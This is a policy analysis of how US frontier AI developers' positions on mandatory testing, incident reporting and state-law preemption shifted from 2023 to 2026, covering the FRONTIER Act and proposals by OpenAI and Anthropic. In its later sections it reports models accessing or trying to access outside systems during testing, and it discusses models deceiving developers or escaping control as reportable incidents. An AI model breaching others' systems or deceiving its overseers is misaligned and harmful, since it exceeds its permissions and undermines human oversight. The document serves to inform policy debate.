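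Most of Meta's submission defended open models, according to Platformer. Meta argued that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the race with China and let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. It urged federal agencies to use open models and warned that differing state rules would raise costs and stifle innovation, PYMNTS reported. Neither outlet mentioned a position from Meta on required testing or reporting.

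Microsoft asked for faster permits for data centers, a stronger electric grid, training for workers and access to government data. It also supported NIST and wanted stronger protection against AI-enabled fraud. PYMNTS reported that it backed legislation against deepfake fraud. Such laws deal with what criminals do with AI and would not give the government information about models in training.

Meta and Microsoft both belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit whose other members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In its *Response to the Request for Information* (2025), the Forum supported voluntary evaluations by government experts before and after release, reasoning that the government holds intelligence about weapons that no company has. It wanted NIST and the Energy Department's national laboratories to improve the science of testing, and suggested test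 facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories. It did not ask for mandates or preemption. A joint body usually publishes what none of its members strongly objects to, so the response is good evidence of what the members agreed on, but not of what Meta or Microsoft wanted for itself.

### Whether the industry turned against regulation

Some commentators saw the submissions as a retreat. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, thought the companies were overjoyed at the chance to tell Trump not to regulate them in any meaningful way. He counted the word "safety" once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and not at all in Meta's. OpenAI actually used it at least three times, once in AISI's name. Word counts are also weak evidence because every company was writing for an administration that disliked the word. Comparing each company's requests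 with its earlier ones is more useful.

The charge fits OpenAI best. In 2023 it supported licensing, with voluntary commitments as a stopgap. By March 2025 it proposed only voluntary cooperation at the federal level, and it also wanted protection from state laws.

Anthropic softened its position but did not reverse it. In 2023 it wanted a mandatory register of training runs, and in October 2024 it wanted a law on publishing safety policies. In March 2025 it asked the White House only to encourage disclosure, and it attached a condition to mandatory testing. But it cited its own 2024 essay to support that condition, which suggests that it still believed the argument and had adjusted the request to its audience.

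In 2025 Google still preferred sector regulators and rules based on use, as it had in 2023. It had also accepted some required disclosure for high-risk systems in 2023, but in 2025 it put more emphasis on the dangers of disclosure and discussed legal duties for high-risk systems mainly to limit the developer's share of them.

Meta had supported standards, but no earlier call by the company for a federal mandate has come to light, so it had little to reverse in 2025. In a filing to the NTIA, Meta (2024) strongly supported work by NIST and others on evaluations and on "external validation, such as red-teaming", and it wanted standard thresholds for measuring risk. But it described these as guidance on "how and whether we decide to release certain models", which left the decision with Meta.

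Microsoft had gone furthest in 2023, when it proposed licenses for both models and data centers. Neither Axios nor PYMNTS mentioned licensing in covering Microsoft's 2025 submission. The company probably did not ask for licenses again, since such a request would have been news that March, but there is no evidence that it opposed them.

### The Action Plan and the companies' responses

The White House released its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan affirmed the work of CAISI (formerly AISI) in evaluating frontier models for national security problems. This was close to what Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each requested. The plan also backed research into how models work internally, how to control them and how to make them resist attack.

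Trump's AI plan did much less on reporting. It consisted of recommendations to federal agencies, so it could not by itself create a reporting mandate or override state law. One recommendation pointed toward lighter oversight. The White House told the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to review investigations begun under Biden for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". Microsoft stood to gain from this, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025). Meta got support for its main cause, since the plan encouraged open-source and open-weight AI, as VentureBeat reported.

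Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, called the announcement "incredibly important" for jobs, the economy and national security (quoted in Fox Business, *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*). In a later submission to OSTP, OpenAI (2025) was pleased that the plan recognized the need for chips, data, talent and energy. Neither comment dealt with testing or reporting. We found no statement from Google or Microsoft on those parts of the plan.

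Anthropic responded the day the plan was released. It praised the plan's support for CAISI and urged the administration to keep investing in it, but wanted the plan to do more on transparency. It called for requiring leading developers to meet "basic and publicly-verifiable standards" for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, including public reporting on their safety tests and their models' capabilities, ideally under a single national standard. In March it had asked the government only to encourage disclosure.

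Anthropic argued that a standard need not slow anyone down, because it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. It added that it had recently activated stronger protections against weapons misuse for its Claude Opus 4 model. Even if the leading companies already do these things, a law would add something by covering companies without such a framework and stopping the others from abandoning theirs under competitive pressure. A law would also suit Anthropic, which already met much of the standard it was proposing.

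Anthropic also took a position on state laws, which it had not done in March. It shared the administration's concern about a patchwork of inconsistent rules. But it called a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected at the start of July, "too blunt an instrument", and it opposed stopping states from protecting their citizens if the federal government failed to act. Anthropic wanted the national standard in place before any preemption, whereas OpenAI and Google had asked for preemption without specifying a binding federal duty to replace the state rules.

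## Proposals for binding federal oversight in 2026

In 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI, the company behind the Grok models, voluntarily agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024, but in 2026 each told Congress that voluntary measures were no longer enough.

### Voluntary review and a sudden restriction

In June the White House issued an executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, that let companies submit models for government review before release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy blueprint dated June 2, called the order "an important step forward" but asked for a law to build on it.

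In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that testing of models' cyber abilities had already begun while the administration was still working out standards and timelines for it, and he asked for a consistent process. In September, The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* described the review rules as secret and said that the companies that had read them were the incumbents. If so, outsiders could not judge how demanding the reviews were, and a company could still decline one.

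The government could also act forcefully without a settled process. On June 12 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). This episode matters for the later argument over who should be able to block a model.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

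In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required frontier developers to disclose information about their models and submit to a form of outside audit. The 269-page draft also dealt with the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

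The draft would also have preempted state AI laws for three years, which drew much of the criticism. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

On July 23 the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which turned one part of the draft into a bill. They narrowed the preemption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate how people and businesses use AI.

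The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers above it in this table. The dollar amounts cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Which developers | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
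| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier to assess whether safeguards are adequate |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Such an incident could be a theft of model weights, a loss of control, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that reveals greater danger. If someone might imminently die or suffer serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

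Large developers would also normally send the department a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This is the bill's closest equivalent to the quarterly reports that BIS proposed in 2024, and it would cover unreleased models, which the 2023 commitments left out. But registration would mostly give the government a company's ownership and contact details, and would not require advance notice of training runs as BIS's proposal did.

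The bill has two kinds of outside check. The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could easily pass. An "independent verification organization" would have to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, and would report at least every six months. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a loose standard because a developer can nearly always predict enormous benefits.

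Commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers. It could also raise the thresholds that determine which developers the bill covers, but not lower them. This looks like a mistake, because if better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computation, Commerce would need to lower the compute threshold to keep those companies covered.

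Fines for breaking the reporting rules could reach $1 million per violation per day, far above the DPA's maximum.

The emergency power goes well beyond reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk means a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. The process would work as follows:

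1. A verifier that found such a risk would refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could also act without a referral.
2. The secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent, the secretary could skip this step.
3. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh one.
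4. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that in August a cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a September committee session to amend the bill and vote on it. He also wanted to add language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor as of September 17. No later vote on the FRONTIER Act has been found.

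### OpenAI returns to mandatory rules

In 2025, OpenAI proposed only voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the federal government. In its June 2026 blueprint, it asked Congress to require companies to test for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, secure their model weights and protect whistleblowers. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI also opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability, although in 2025 it had asked for liability protection for companies that cooperated.

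The blueprint's most ambitious proposal was to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once the agency had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that this requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with new models. An administration that disliked the evaluations could weaken them by understaffing the agency. Still, developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and their own response, which would make it embarrassing to release a model against the agency's advice.

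OpenAI wanted to reach a national standard through what it called "reverse federalism". States would pass similar laws modeled on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and Congress would then adopt their common elements and preempt state rules on the same risks. In July, Lehane warned states against "mission creep" into national security and highly technical reviews. He also called the work of Obernolte and Trahan a productive step and said many of its provisions were "worthy of support".

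His tone was more urgent on September 9. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national regulation before Congress adjourned. The federal framework he described had five parts:

- common requirements for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity protections
- clear rules for reporting incidents
- greater national preparedness
- shared ways to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build increasingly capable successors

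He also wanted to require developers to monitor their models for behavior that violates human intent and to show that their safeguards work. If a model in development or testing broke through another organization's security and got into its protected systems, the developer would have to notify that organization promptly in writing. This went further than the June blueprint, which had asked for incident reports only on deployed models.

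Lehane described an alignment test before deployment as something OpenAI had adopted for its own Astra model, and did not ask Congress to require it. The Next Web nevertheless listed compulsory tests of this kind among OpenAI's demands.

OpenAI endorsed four California bills the same day. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent safety assessors, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. The other two cover children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

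The Next Web questioned the company's motives, arguing that leading labs already did everything on the list and that smaller companies would find the same rules expensive. Lehane wanted the rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced labs, which weakens this objection. The proposal's timing is more telling, because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently accessed, or tried to access, outside systems during testing. OpenAI was asking for a duty to disclose a kind of incident it had just experienced. Its request may reflect both genuine alarm and a wish to help shape rules that were likely to come anyway.

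On September 15, Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits. OpenAI did not endorse the whole act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. OpenAI had already asked for mandatory federal audits in June, but its September statement was notable because it concerned an actual bill.

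### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic spent 2025 asking for transparency rules. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation", and compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs. The company's detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

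These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act.

An outside evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, question the company and publish a review. Anthropic recognized that companies might shop around for lenient evaluators. It suggested that the government rate evaluators, explore licensing them, and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

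Anthropic also thought the government should eventually be able to block or deter the release of dangerous models, but it offered several options for how to do this. An agency might order remedies itself, or it might have to ask a court for them. In an emergency, a remedy could take effect immediately and lapse if a court did not uphold it.

Anthropic said Congress should not preempt state laws without a federal regime at least as strong as "the strongest measures proposed in this framework".

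### The draft bill and its critics

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

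The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These harm thresholds and the 72-hour deadline closely match those in the FRONTIER Act.

| Issue | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
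|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate the largest developers | Verifiers licensed by Commerce | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| How Commerce blocks a model | Issues an order, which the developer can challenge | Petitions a federal court for an order |
| Power to set standards | Commerce sets minimum requirements | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |
| States | Cannot add duties on the three preempted subjects | Similar, and also cannot suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

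Hashim (2026) made the fullest case against the draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. He argued that without licensing, nothing would guarantee the quality of evaluators, and quoted Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft's rigidity made this worse, because it preempted state laws and left Commerce unable to set standards, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

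The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law.

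Hashim credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But the draft also fell short of Anthropic's own framework on evaluators and preemption. It contained no licensing, and it would have preempted state laws without the strong federal regime that Anthropic had set as its condition in June.

### Anthropic's reply and the case for courts

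Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the criticism within days. He said the draft translated the framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

He conceded most on preemption, where he said Anthropic would rewrite the language to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds, which came from California law. No revised text has been found.

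Cimino mostly defended the draft's approach to blocking models. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but the bar should not be so high that the government could never use it. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models make abuse a practical concern. An official who can suspend a product by order can also threaten to do so to punish a company or extract concessions, and a court hearing makes that harder. However, Cimino said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, so it might not prevent restrictions like those in June.

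Mowshowitz agreed that abuse was a serious danger but wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward, because some AI disasters might be irreversible. Cimino had compared the draft to workplace safety law, and Mowshowitz replied that this law lets a court issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

The FRONTIER Act seems to handle this tradeoff better. A developer would lose up to 45 days to a mistaken provisional order, and the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Under Anthropic's draft, a dangerous model could stay available while Commerce prepared its case and the court considered it. Anthropic had already thought of a compromise, since its June list of options included an emergency remedy much like the provisional order.

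### Google, Meta and Microsoft

OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions do not show where Google, Microsoft and Meta stand. Google and Microsoft accepted voluntary testing by CAISI, but a company can do that and still oppose a mandate. In July, while discussing international standards, Lehane praised "thoughtful ideas" in a new paper by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, but that does not establish Google's view of the FRONTIER Act. Meta was not one of the three companies in the 2026 testing agreements, and its part in the testing incidents does not show which disclosure rules it would accept.

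### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

While Congress considered these bills, the Federal Trade Commission used its existing subpoena power to demand safety information from OpenAI and Anthropic. But a subpoena goes only to the companies an agency chooses, and it works best when officials already know what to ask about. The FRONTIER Act would require every covered developer to report incidents that the government might otherwise never hear of.
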